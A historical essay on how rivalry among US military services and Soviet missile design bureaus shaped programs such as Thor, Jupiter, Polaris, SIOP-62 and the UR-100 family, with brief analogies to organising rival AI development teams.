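Deveraux concludes that the government's handling of missiles strained a shrinking defence budget and held back the modernisation of conventional weapons. In November 1955, however, the Defense Department expected to spend only $89 million on IRBMs in 1956 and $269 million in 1957, less than 1 per cent of that year's $38.5 billion defence budget. These forecasts may have been far too low. The Thor's contractor estimated that 47 test launches would cost $6.5 million, but by the planned end of the program it had spent $9.6 million on 16, more than four times as much per launch.

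The cost of duplication is only what the government would have saved by choosing one missile, and none of these sums measures that. An earlier pair of missiles, the Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus, had nearly the same range, speed and explosive power, and each cost $200 million to develop, according to Time. Developing only one would have saved about $200 million of the $400 million total, or less if it had needed changes to suit both services.

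The argument for funding both missiles as insurance is that nobody knew in 1955 which design would work. Wilson's department called the Jupiter an alternative to the Thor, so the two programs were nominally parallel development. Their designs also differed in places. The Jupiter had a nose cone whose surface wears away in the heat of re-entry, and the Air Force later planned to replace the copper nose cones of its own Atlas and Titan ICBMs with cones of that type. But having two programs did not protect against every failure, because the same company made the engines for both missiles, with nearly identical fuel pumps. A weakness in those pumps destroyed missiles in both programs.

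*The Great Missile Hoax*, published in the Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, argues that a government should fund two approaches only while they are truly competitive in schedule, performance and technology, and should otherwise drop one. The association meant this as an argument against the Jupiter, but the Jupiter was at least as competitive as the Thor on the test record to May 1958.

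It seems reasonable to describe the two programs up to 1957 as insurance against one of them failing, even though they began as a compromise between the services. Producing both missiles is harder to defend. Each had flown by then, and a government that wanted more missiles quickly could have ordered more of one type. Making both required two sets of ground equipment and two training programs for about 105 missiles. But after Sputnik, delay looked worse than waste, and the committee had given the secretary no recommendation.

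### Whether the rivalry cut testing

In captive testing, engineers fasten a complete missile to a stand and run its engine before flight. In March 1955 the head of the Air Force's research command wrote that there was no justification for expensive flight tests without it. Yet the Air Force began flying the Thor 16 months before the missile's first full-duration captive test, which took place in May 1958. The Army fired every assembled Jupiter on a stand before launching it.

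GAO considered the better Jupiter results conclusive evidence for captive testing. But 22 launch attempts are too few to support that conclusion, and GAO conceded that nobody could trace particular Thor failures to the missing tests. The two programs' testing also differed less than GAO's conclusion suggests. The Army counted a firing of 25 to 30 seconds as full-duration, while a full Thor firing lasted 160 seconds. All but one of the early Thors had a short firing on the launch stand, and the exception exploded there. The auditors had looked only briefly at the Jupiter, and the Air Force disputed their findings while withholding many of its records.

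Still, the Air Force gave up testing to save time. Its November 1955 plan called for a "maximum risk" program that accepted failures to get an early demonstration. Even this plan scheduled captive tests two months before the first flight. Then the companies competing to build the Thor's airframe promised earlier flights, and the Air Force moved its schedule up by seven months, although its own evaluators thought the promised dates were probably too optimistic. The evaluators called one bidder "conservative" for planning more test firings. The Air Force and the winning company also argued over who would pay for the test stands, which opened ten months late.

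Companies competing for a state contract promised speed, and the buyer then gave up a safeguard. This bidding was closer to a race than the argument over money, which was not one. However, the companies were competing with each other, and the audit does not connect the new schedule to the Army.

There is more reason to suspect that rivalry with the Army influenced the Air Force in September 1957, when it began a "crash" series of Thor launches while the committee was comparing the two missiles. The Air Force wanted to show a flight at maximum range as soon as possible, which would have helped the Thor's case. For one launch, the team removed 4,369 pounds from the missile, which then flew 2,400 miles. However, the Soviet Union had announced its first successful ICBM test in late August, which explains the rush equally well. The rivalry certainly raised costs, but the evidence that it also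 reduced testing is circumstantial.

It is also hard to explain why such a rivalry would have made only one side careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, weak teams take more risks than strong ones when each knows only its own capability. The Army was in the weaker position, with a lower-priority missile that it was not allowed to operate, yet it tested more, partly because it already had a test stand from earlier programs.

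The Army and the Air Force handled the faulty fuel pumps differently. After losing two Jupiters in late 1957, the Army postponed its launches for about three months, found that bearings in the pumps were failing at high altitude, and modified every engine. None of its next ten flights after the first successful one failed for that reason. On 12 May 1958 the Army reviewed its results with the Air Force, which had already decided to fit the improved bearing parts to new engines but not to those it had received. The Air Force did not want to delay its flights without stronger evidence of danger. Both missiles were in production by then, so the Air Force was no longer competing for selection.

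According to GAO, the Air Force could have modified the missiles due to fly from July onwards without delay. In August a bearing failed in a pump that lacked the improved bearing parts, destroying the Thor carrying the first American Moon probe. In September the Air Force lost an Atlas to a pump failure. The Air Force then fitted the improved parts to the rest of its test missiles.

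## Competition for a mission: the Navy and the Air Force from the B-36 to Polaris

By the time the Navy left the Jupiter program in December 1956, it had been competing with the Air Force for a decade over who would deliver nuclear weapons, and much of the defence budget depended on the outcome. The Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons as a cheap way to protect allies, and the Air Force's budget grew from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to the Cato Institute (2013), a think tank that considers the American arsenal larger than necessary. Because Eisenhower held down total military spending, the increase came essentially out of the Army's and Navy's budgets.

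Each service also believed that the other had started the fight. Air Force leaders saw naval aviation as a threat to their bombing mission, as Neufeld (1990) writes in an official Air Force history, while the Navy resented the Air Force's monopoly on delivering the atomic bomb. The dispute affected vocabulary too. From 1951 the Air Force tried to replace "guided missile" with "pilotless aircraft". Rosenberg (1964), in *The Air Force and the National Guided Missile Program*, explains that it did so to keep the other services away from its missions. The Air Force gave up the new term in 1954 under pressure from the Army and Navy.

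### The bomber and the carrier

Air Force leaders thought that strategic bombing had won the Second World War, and they blamed any shortfall in its results on the diversion of bombers to help the Army and Navy. Naval officers thought that the Pacific campaigns had proved the value of aircraft carriers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Battle of the B-36* (1996) traces the public feud of 1949 to the struggle of 1945 to 1947, when the airmen were trying to become an independent service.

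In 1947, Congress created the Air Force and placed it, the Army and the Navy under one secretary of defense. The Key West agreement of 1948 then gave the Air Force strategic bombing and let the Navy keep its own aircraft. Neither step ended the dispute between the two services. General Carl Spaatz, the Air Force chief of staff, still thought his service should control all military aircraft. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations (the Navy's senior officer), set up an office, OP-23, under Captain Arleigh Burke. Historians describe its role as countering the arguments for unification. Meanwhile, President Truman kept cutting the budget the services shared.

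The Navy wanted a very large carrier, the *United States*, whose aircraft could carry atomic bombs, while the Air Force wanted more of its intercontinental bomber, the B-36. The two programs drew on the same limited funds and seemed to do the same job. In May 1948 Denfeld told Congress that the Joint Chiefs had agreed to the carrier, and Spaatz publicly contradicted him. The chiefs then voted for the carrier, with only the Air Force opposed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, the Navy's own account, reports that Louis Johnson reopened the question after becoming secretary of defense on 28 March 1949, and that this time the Army sided with the Air Force. On 23 April, five days after the shipyard had laid the keel, Johnson cancelled the carrier without consulting Denfeld or the secretary of the Navy, John Sullivan, who resigned.

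Cedric Worth, a civilian assistant to the Navy's under secretary, had by then written an anonymous paper attacking the B-36, with help from an officer in OP-23. The paper alleged that Johnson and the secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, had promoted the bomber because of corruption and improper influence. In April Worth gave copies to members of Congress and to Glenn Martin, an aircraft manufacturer who competed with the bomber's maker. A congressman who opposed the B-36 used the charges in a speech, and the House Armed Services Committee opened hearings on 9 August. No witness could support the charges, and at the end of the month Worth admitted writing the paper. Captain John Crommelin, a naval aviator on the Joint Chiefs' staff, later admitted encouraging Worth to write it, according to Time's *I Can't Stand It Any Longer*.

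The committee had also agreed to examine the services' missions, so the hearings resumed on 6 October. Francis Matthews, the new secretary of the Navy, had told his officers to moderate their criticism of the Air Force, and some of them laughed during his testimony. One officer after another criticised the B-36 and defended carriers, and the press called the affair the Revolt of the Admirals. On 13 October Denfeld contradicted his civilian superiors by condemning the cancellation of the *United States*. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accused the Navy's leaders of undermining civilian control of the military. On 27 October Truman approved the removal of Denfeld, whose successor closed OP-23.

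Unification had not ended the contest, and in one respect it had raised the stakes. A single secretary could now quickly decide a service's future, so each service had more to gain from winning him over and more to fear if its rival did. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the revolt to this concentration of power, which officers feared would leave the services unable to argue their own case. The secretary could cancel a ship and the president could remove an admiral, but the Navy could still appeal to Congress and the newspapers. Defence budgets tripled after the Korean War began in June 1950, and in 1951 the Navy ordered a very large carrier after all, the *Forrestal*. The extra money eased the rivalry, at least for a time, which reorganisation had failed to do.

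The contest damaged the information available to the officials overseeing the two services. When they tried to judge the B-36, they received false accusations from one side and a publicity campaign from the other. The contest did not involve racing, since nobody skipped a test to get a carrier or a bomber into service first.

### A missile for submarines

Burke had been close to the losing side in 1949, but he became chief of naval operations in August 1955. That year the Navy set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn to adapt the Army's Jupiter missile for use at sea. The Navy already had the Regulus, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* notes that a submarine had to surface to fire it, which left the submarine exposed to attack.

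The Jupiter was poorly suited to submarines. It was very large and burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures. A crew would have had to store the oxygen on board and load it shortly before launch. Solid fuel could stay inside the missile, ready to burn, but it gave less thrust for its weight, so a solid-fuel missile small enough for a submarine also needed a much lighter warhead. One of the nuclear laboratories promised such a warhead in 1956, and the Navy then gave up on Jupiter and began work on Polaris.

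These were good engineering reasons, but the Navy also had an institutional motive. In January 1957 Admiral Ruthven Libby, Burke's deputy for plans, argued that the country should put its missiles to sea because missiles on land would draw Soviet attacks onto American soil. When a colleague reacted warily, Libby denied that the Navy was envious of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers. But he added that submarines could "supplant" SAC "in substantial measure". In *How Much is Enough?*, a collection of declassified Navy documents, Burr (2009) comments that this language would have given Air Force leaders nightmares.

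The first Polaris submarine was on patrol within range of the Soviet Union by the end of 1960. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, credits Raborn's office with developing and fielding the system in the five years from 1955. Only four of those years came after the switch to solid fuel. The Thor had taken about three years and seven months from approval to its first alert, but it was launched from fixed sites above ground, while Polaris had to be fired from under water, which many people had thought unachievable.

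### How the Special Projects Office protected its program

Raborn's office became famous for a management method called PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. PERT divides a project into tasks and records which tasks must wait for others. For each task, engineers estimate an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b, and the expected duration is

(a + 4m + b)/6

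If the three estimates are 2, 4 and 12 weeks, the expected duration is 5 weeks. A computer then adds the expected durations along every chain of dependent tasks. The longest chain sets the likely finishing date, so managers know where a delay would hold up the whole project.

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist who wants more rivalry between the services, found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT, the program's management system, served as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it. In a separate essay on PERT, Sapolsky concluded that the method had nothing directly to do with Polaris's technical success, but that the office encouraged the belief that it did because the belief was useful. For a while, the right people had to believe in the system, whether or not its parts worked or even existed. According to a passage from the book quoted in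 Laufer (2014), the office won its battles for money and priority and kept the auditors away. Laufer also quotes the later writers Davies and Hobday, who attribute the success to leadership, good management and a shared commitment, and say that the office used PERT mainly to impress visitors.

Scholars still generally accept this finding. *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (Engwall, 2012) reviewed Sapolsky's book forty years later to give it the credit Engwall thought it deserved. The older belief that PERT accelerated the Polaris schedule still appears in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, a recent student paper by Chao.

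Freedom from review probably helped the engineers, and the Air Force had cut the levels of review for its own missiles to get the same freedom. But the Air Force's superiors knew which reviews they had given up, while visitors to the Special Projects Office believed they were seeing how the office controlled the program. These accounts do not suggest that Raborn's team used its independence to skip tests, but a supervisor relying on PERT charts might not have noticed if it had.

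In the spring of 1958, the secretary of defense invited each service to comment on the others' programs. The Army called Polaris unproven, and the Air Force questioned its accuracy and asked whether a submerged submarine could stay on alert and receive orders. These were reasonable questions about a weapon that nobody had yet tested as a complete system, and Burke had warned his admirals in March to avoid "wild claims". The Air Force was also planning a competing missile, a solid-fuel ICBM called Minuteman. Burke told his admirals that the Air Force was making "drastic claims" about Minuteman's low cost and early completion in order to kill Polaris. A leader who listened to both the Navy and the Air Force could learn each missile's weaknesses, but had to allow for exaggeration about its strengths.

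### The contest over targets

Burke linked Polaris to a theory of how many nuclear weapons the country needed, which the Navy called finite deterrence. Under this theory, if submarines could survive any attack, the United States needed only enough missiles to destroy a limited list of Soviet cities and centres of government. A Navy report of December 1957 argued that ten weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. Burke thought that about 40 submarines with 16 missiles each, alongside some bombers and ICBMs, would be a reasonable force. He also thought this force would be safer, because a president whose missiles could survive an attack would not have to launch them on an uncertain warning.

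The Air Force favoured counterforce, a strategy of attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and other military targets, which required many more weapons. Its officers argued that a threat to cities alone would not stop Soviet aggression against American allies, and that it gave up any chance of winning a war. Each service's strategy suited its own weapons. The Navy's Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to destroy heavily protected military sites but could threaten cities, while the Air Force's long list of military targets justified a large fleet of bombers and ICBMs.

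In 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, proposed a single strategic command that would also control the Polaris submarines. Burke answered that retaliation should not depend on one commander, and he kept the first submarines under the admiral who headed the Atlantic Command. But as nuclear weapons spread among the services, several commanders were planning to strike the same targets, and conferences had failed to sort out the duplication. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, an Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs, proposed that SAC prepare one national target list and one war plan. The Army, Navy and Marines objected that a single plan implied a single command.

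The Air Force then changed its approach. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, had advised his superiors to concentrate on the plan and stop asking for command of the submarines, because that request would provoke strong opposition. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that they could have a single plan without settling who commanded the forces. Power reluctantly agreed. In June 1960 the Air Force chief of staff presented this "lesser solution" to Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense.

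After several meetings in July, the Joint Chiefs were still split. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, reconstructs the argument from their papers. The Army and Navy wanted limits on explosions at ground level, which spread the most radioactive fallout, while the Air Force saw no need for more limits. The Navy and Marines wanted the Joint Chiefs to prepare the plan. The Air Force wanted SAC to do it, partly because SAC had powerful computers. (A Navy investigation in October found that SAC used them for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.)

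On 11 August Burke made his case to Eisenhower in a two-hour meeting. Twining said the Navy would sabotage a trial of the new system, but the president dismissed the charge. Eisenhower wanted the opening strikes to be simultaneous and fully integrated, and he supported Gates. Under the resulting compromise, the Navy kept command of its submarines, and a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, with officers from every service, would prepare the target list and the war plan. But the staff worked at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, and Power became its director while still commanding SAC. The Joint Chiefs set the staff's policy and reviewed its work. Burke told the secretary of the Navy that the Air Force's leaders were "smart and ruthless" and used the same techniques as the Communists. He thought the Navy's members of the staff would have no more influence than a bug encased in plastic, but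 he promised to send experienced officers and make the system work.

### One plan and more weapons

The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, took effect on 1 April 1961. If the United States struck first with its full force, the plan called for more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. In retaliation, the forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. A White House memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), gives slightly different counts of about 3,400 weapons for the full force and almost 1,500 for the alert force. Fred Kaplan, one of two researchers who saw Burke's files before the Navy reclassified them, reported an estimate of 285 million deaths from the full attack.

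The numbers were high partly because the policy required a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to the most important military targets. Suppose each weapon has a chance p of destroying its target, independently of the others. The chance that n weapons all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so reaching a required chance P of success takes

n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p)

weapons. The table shows the result when p is one half. This value is only an illustration, but the last column would be the same for any p.

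| Required chance of destroying the target | Weapons per target | Compared with the 90% requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.7 | 0.5 times |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 97% | 5.1 | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2 times |

Herbert York, the Defense Department's director of research, gave Robert McNamara, Gates's successor, almost exactly these ratios in February 1961. He said that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99 per cent would double them. Burke had complained that the planners were using 97 per cent for 202 of their targets. They also counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation, and left out the effects of weapons that missed, although Burke pointed out that these would kill many people too. The plan would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with a single 22-kiloton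 bomb.

David Rosenberg, the other researcher (not the Air Force historian Max Rosenberg), published the most influential explanation of these numbers, *The Origins of Overkill*, in 1983. In Burr's summary, SAC's growing power and independence gave the Air Force a decisive advantage over the other services. Intelligence estimates kept adding targets, and the longer list supported the Air Force's requests for more weapons. Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's doubts but could not change the outcome. In November 1960 his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the planning rules might create unjustified demands for forces. Eisenhower said afterwards that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rosenberg concludes that the president had come to see that the joint plan, which was meant to control force requirements, might drive them up.

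The joint staff inherited the large arsenal, which had grown throughout the 1950s. One defence agency study found that the alert force met the official damage requirements without greatly exceeding them, but the critics said the requirements themselves were excessive. The Joint Chiefs, including Burke, had approved the requirements in August. The plan's first reviewers in the Army and Navy then objected to them, and General George Decker, the Army chief of staff, complained that the planners had simply used whatever weapons were available.

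Rivalry therefore accounts for only part of the excess. The joint staff ended the duplication caused by separate planning, but it put one competitor in charge of calculating how many weapons everyone needed. The Navy's smaller estimate survived only as a dissent. Anyone merging rival AI teams would similarly have to choose who sets the tests and decides how much computing power each approach needs.

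### Whether the rivalry was worth its cost

The best evidence in favour of the rivalry is that Polaris could survive an attack. Bombers at known airfields and early missiles at fixed sites were vulnerable to a surprise strike, but a submarine at sea was very hard to find. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, argues that intense competition led the Navy to develop Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, and that the Air Force then made its own land-based forces less vulnerable. He compares this with Trident II, a later submarine missile that the Navy developed to complement land-based forces after the services had learned to cooperate. No similar improvement followed in that case. He concludes that civilian leaders can use competition between services to change military doctrine.

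Two cases cannot settle the question, and Cote describes the link in the second case as weaker. Technology also differed between the two periods. Solid-fuel missiles, which suit protected underground silos, became available at the same time as Polaris, so the Air Force might have improved its forces anyway. Cote is also not a fully independent source of support for Sapolsky's view, since Sapolsky supervised his thesis. Still, the argument fits Polaris better than it would fit Thor and Jupiter. Those two missiles stood on similar exposed sites, so having both added little protection against a surprise attack, whereas Polaris guarded against a failure that would have disabled them both.

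Critics argue that the government paid for this protection without giving up what it was meant to replace. In early 1960 Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". He asked why the country also needed other missiles, bombers and overseas bases, and was told that this was "someone else's problem". Each service could justify its own program, but none had a reason to work out when the total was enough. McNamara eventually supported 41 Polaris submarines, very close to Burke's figure, and 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a compromise with the Air Force, which had wanted many more. In 1964 he calculated that 400 weapons could destroy almost three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number would add little.

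Exaggerated threats also made it harder to choose between missile programs. Symington, the former Air Force secretary and by then a senator, repeatedly warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and he and John F. Kennedy used fears of a "missile gap" against the Eisenhower administration. Burke was not alarmed by the supposed gap, but he also had an interest in playing it down, because a large Soviet lead would have strengthened the case for a bigger ICBM force. Eisenhower, who was unsure of Soviet capabilities, supported both Polaris and a large Minuteman force. The excess came from politicians' desire to look strong on defence and uncertainty about the enemy, as well as from interservice rivalry.

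A single, unified service might have built Polaris, because the idea had support outside the Navy. Six months before Burke took office, Killian's panel had recommended a missile that ships could carry, and Eisenhower could have ordered one. But the project would have needed protection through years of doubt about whether it could work. In a unified service, the officers who wanted Minuteman would have sat on the same budget committee as Raborn, probably with more votes. The Navy had lost the carrier *United States* this way once the Army joined the Air Force against it. As late as 1961, a senior admiral thought the Air Force was too entrenched for a large share of its funds to be moved to submarines.

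A unified service would most likely have built a submarine missile later and in smaller numbers, perhaps after the vulnerability of its land bases had become embarrassing. It might also have bought fewer weapons overall, though SAC's part in the first war plan gives little reason to expect restraint from a service that bomber officers controlled.

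## Designers and their political patrons: the Soviet missile bureaus

American officers who lost an argument inside the Pentagon could take it to Congress or the newspapers, as the Navy did in 1949. A Soviet missile designer worked in secret for a state with no independent legislature or press, so he could appeal only to a minister, a marshal or the party leader. A patron in high office therefore helped a great deal, but could not guarantee success. In 1964 Khrushchev cancelled a missile from the bureau that employed his son. In 1969 Brezhnev let two competing bureaus go ahead, although he had once been party secretary in the region where one of them was based.

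### How a missile won approval

Officially, a bureau submitted a proposal, sometimes in response to a military requirement, and a commission of experts reviewed it. For the most important weapons, Khrushchev or Brezhnev ordered the review, and Keldysh of the Academy of Sciences often led it. The Military-Industrial Commission then compared the proposals, and the party and government issued a joint decree.

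These decrees were very detailed. Budanov (2018), in *Система планирования в ракетостроительной отрасли СССР накануне Карибского кризиса*, a study of planning in the Soviet missile industry, describes one from January 1959. It ordered 350 R-12 medium-range missiles, 20 R-7s (the first Soviet ICBM) and other types, and named the factories that would build them and the suppliers of components. Such plans quickly became outdated because designers kept producing better missiles. The state replaced the Dal system with a more advanced one before the Dal was finished.

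A chief designer could bypass the procedure at almost every stage, for example by speaking to the leader before any expert had seen his proposal. Korolev gained this access in February 1956, when his R-5M became the first missile to carry a live nuclear warhead to its target. A week later Khrushchev and other leaders visited his bureau. Khrushchev recalled that they walked round the rocket "like peasants at a bazaar". According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, Korolev could telephone Khrushchev directly from then on.

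A designer could invoke the Soviet leader's name when dealing with lower officials. Glushko, the engine designer, once claimed the "repeated, direct, and personal instruction of N. S. Khrushchev" for his work on large engines. Siddiqi, in *Fighting Each Other*, describes officials who were too afraid of powerful patrons to refuse a designer's demands. Many leaders of the Military-Industrial Commission were veterans of the missile industry and on good terms with its designers. The commission often approved several proposals for the same requirement rather than offend anyone's patron.

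Designers were rarely able to reopen a government decision once the decree was signed, but Korolev did so with his R-9 missile. In May 1959 the leadership approved the R-9, an ICBM with engines by Glushko. At the end of the year Korolev wrote to Brezhnev, who then supervised missiles for the party, asking to replace Glushko with Kuznetsov, the aircraft-engine designer. Glushko protested to the Military-Industrial Commission. Korolev lost, and the ministry in charge forbade him to test any engine but Glushko's for the missile.

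In 1966 the commission tried to close the first of these routes with a decree that required a designer to circulate a detailed technical justification, called an advance plan, before he spoke to the top leaders about a weapon. An official history credits the decree with a large role in eliminating excessive spending. The most expensive dispute between missile designers came three years later.

### Four designers and their supporters

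| Designer | Bureau | Main work | Industry until 1965 | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Korolev | OKB-1, near Moscow | R-7 and R-9 missiles, spacecraft | Defence technology | Khrushchev, after 1956 |
| Mikhail Yangel | OKB-586, Dnepropetrovsk | R-16 and R-36 missiles | Defence technology | The military, and ties to Brezhnev |
| Vladimir Chelomei | OKB-52, Reutov, near Moscow | UR-100, UR-200 and UR-500 rockets | Aviation | Khrushchev, until October 1964 |
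| Valentin Glushko | OKB-456, Khimki, near Moscow | Large rocket engines | Defence technology | The military |

Glushko was in the safest position of the four. In the early 1960s the military wanted missiles that could stand fuelled and ready, and he had turned his bureau to storable propellants. Siddiqi finds that he won the major contracts for these missiles' large first-stage engines, so he could prosper whichever missile designer won. This security helped him keep up his quarrel with Korolev over fuel for the Moon rocket.

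Yangel's missiles also used storable propellants. His R-16 exploded on its launch pad in 1960, killing many people, but he stayed in charge of his bureau and the military kept buying his missiles.

Chelomei came from the aviation industry, where many firms were losing work because of Khrushchev's enthusiasm for rockets. At the beginning of the 1960s he offered Khrushchev a family of "versatile rockets", the UR series, which would serve as missiles and also launch satellites. The smallest, the UR-100, competed with a design by Yangel. According to *UR-100*, an anonymous article in Military Review, Khrushchev's word decided that contest in Chelomei's favor. Chelomei employed Sergei Khrushchev throughout his rise, though nobody can say how much the connection helped him. A cheap missile that the country could build in large numbers would have appealed to Khrushchev in any case.

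When Khrushchev fell in October 1964, Chelomei lost his most important patron, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes. Korolev quickly lobbied Brezhnev and Dmitri Ustinov, the senior official for the defence industry, to give him Chelomei's project for a flight around the Moon. He also asked the leadership to end all work on the UR-500, Chelomei's heavy rocket, and move its resources to the N1, according to NASA. Chelomei lost the spacecraft. Although a patron had helped him win contracts, by then the state needed the rockets they produced, and he kept both the UR-500 and the UR-100. The UR-100 became the most numerous ICBM the Soviet Union deployed, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *UR-100 ballistic missile family*.

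### The selection of 1964

Chelomei's UR-200 and Yangel's R-36 had similar capabilities. Khrushchev approved both, but the state expected to put only one into mass production. Decrees of March and August 1961 authorised the UR-200, and Chelomei's bureau finished its preliminary design in July 1962. Chelomei also promoted the missile as a launcher for anti-satellite weapons and ocean-surveillance satellites.

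The first two launches, in November 1963 and April 1964, failed. Four more followed by the beginning of August. Khrushchev watched the seventh, on 24 September, before he cancelled the program. His son, puzzled by the choice, wrote that the two rockets "seemed almost identical".

The probable reason is that the UR-200 could not stay fuelled for long, so preparing it for launch took much longer. This was a serious fault in a weapon that might have to be launched within minutes. The Khrunichev factory, which built the missile, admits the problem in an official publication and had no obvious motive to invent it.

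Chelomei's bureau launched two more missiles that it had already built. Khrushchev was ousted between the two flights. After the second, on 20 October, Chelomei telephoned Aleksei Kosygin, the new head of government, to report a success and perhaps revive the program. By Sergei Khrushchev's account, as RussianSpaceWeb relates it, Kosygin rudely told him that launches were the responsible minister's business and that he should report to the minister in future.

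The UR-200 stayed cancelled after Khrushchev lost power. He had seen both missiles fly and had chosen the one from the bureau with weaker personal ties to him. The change of leader gave Chelomei a chance to get the decision reversed, but the new leaders had no reason to help him.

### The small civil war

The next contest, which participants called the "small civil war", took place in the late 1960s and concerned a whole generation of missiles. In 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 modern ICBMs, 982 of them UR-100s, according to archival figures in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). They stood in silos that could withstand a blast pressure of only about two atmospheres. A US first strike would have destroyed most of them, so the force was useful mainly for striking first. The debate was about whether to accept that limitation or pay for missiles that could survive an attack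 and retaliate.

The dispute between Yangel and Chelomei peaked on 28 August 1969 at a meeting of the Defence Council, the leadership's body for military decisions, at Stalin's former dacha near Yalta. Ignatyev (2021) gives the fullest description in *Как ракетно-ядерный щит Советского Союза дал трещину*, an article on the UR-100N and its later faults. Ignatyev represents veterans of the missile industry in Kharkiv and clearly prefers Yangel. The designers and scientists met with Brezhnev, Kosygin, the head of state Nikolai Podgorny, Ustinov, who was now the party secretary for defence, and the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko. Historians generally place Ustinov on Yangel's side and Grechko on Chelomei's.

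Chelomei proposed up to 5,000 fairly cheap missiles in cheap silos, four times as many as the country had. He argued that an enemy would struggle to destroy so many and that no missile defence could stop them all. He opposed digital guidance computers to keep the price down, and he also opposed fitting a missile with several warheads. Ignatyev grants that the plan had some logic but reasonably asks who would build and maintain 5,000 missiles. Yangel proposed fewer, more powerful missiles in strongly protected silos. Each missile would have a digital computer and several warheads that could be aimed at different targets.

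The leaders chose Yangel's strategy and kept both designers. They assigned Yangel's bureau two missiles, the heavy R-36M and the lighter MR UR-100. Chelomei, who had dropped two of his main objections, got the UR-100N, which had six separately aimed warheads and a digital computer. Work on the UR-100N went ahead at his Moscow branch on 2 September 1969, five days after the meeting and almost a year before the decree of 19 August 1970 authorised it.

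The two lighter missiles were similar, according to Podvig's figures. Accuracy here means the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land.

| | MR UR-100 (Yangel) | UR-100N (Chelomei) |
|---|---|---|
| Development began | 1970 | 1970 |
| Entered service | 1975 | 1975 |
| Warheads | 4 | 6 |
| Yield of each warhead | 0.4 megatons | 0.4 megatons |
| Accuracy | 0.7 km | 0.65 km |
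| Deployed in 1979, with upgraded versions | 150 | 300 |
| Of these, in the strongest silos | 50 | 110 |

In 1976 the state began upgrading both Chelomei's missile and Yangel's. By 1984 it had 360 of Chelomei's and 140 of Yangel's, not counting a few that Yangel's bureau had adapted for a command system.

### Why both missiles survived

The usual explanation for Brezhnev's failure to choose between the two designers is that their patrons had roughly equal power. In Siddiqi's account, the designers fought through their patrons, and Brezhnev could not decide. Cant (1998), in *The Development of the SS-20*, drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials and likewise found that personal relationships and bureaucratic rivalries shaped missile procurement throughout the period. If Ustinov and Grechko did stand on opposite sides, a clear choice would have meant overruling either the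 party secretary for defence or the minister who commanded the armed forces.

But patronage does not fully explain the outcomes. Chelomei lost in 1964 although his patron ran the country, and Yangel did not win outright in 1969 despite his ties to Brezhnev. The two leaders may have differed in their willingness to disappoint someone important. Khrushchev was willing, and within weeks his colleagues removed him from office, for many reasons besides missiles. Having seen this, Brezhnev may have been more cautious. Much of the evidence also comes from people who took part. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, warns that participants in the Soviet space program have continued to promote contradictory accounts of the same events, and there is no reason to expect missile designers to be more reliable.

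Podvig is right to treat the dispute about strategy as more than a cover for ambition. The dispute explains why the Soviet Union wanted missiles with several warheads in stronger silos, but not why it needed two types of light missile, since either would have served the strategy that won. The leaders also did not carry out that strategy consistently. In 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were still weak, and most of these held older missiles from Chelomei's bureau.

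The need to keep factories busy better explains the difference between the two selections. In 1964 the UR-200 was still being tested, and the Khrunichev factory in Moscow had the UR-100 to build instead. By 1969 Chelomei's missiles made up nearly four-fifths of the ICBM force and were due for replacement. Choosing only Yangel's design would have taken the replacement work from the factory and from the bureau that knew the existing silos. The UR-100N went into production at Khrunichev in 1974. A government running a merged AI project might similarly find it easier to cancel a model in development than to drop a team whose models its agencies already use.

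The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial, because no record of the Yalta meeting shows a leader worrying about jobs at Khrunichev. Podvig comes closest to confirming it, concluding that the leadership chose the three new missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos. All three explanations are probably partly true, but they explain different things. The debate about strategy determined what kind of missile the country would build, and the interests of the bureaus and their factories explain why it built two. The balance among the patrons made it risky for Brezhnev to object.

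### Insurance, and a fault in the missiles

The second missile had some value as insurance. In 1978 the military fired an operational UR-100N to maximum range, and the warheads missed by far more than the design allowed. A repeat launch gave the same result. About 170 UR-100Ns were deployed that year, with roughly 1,000 warheads, and the military declared them unfit for use. Yangel's missiles remained available, but his R-36M alone would have provided much of this protection, so the fault does little to justify a third type.

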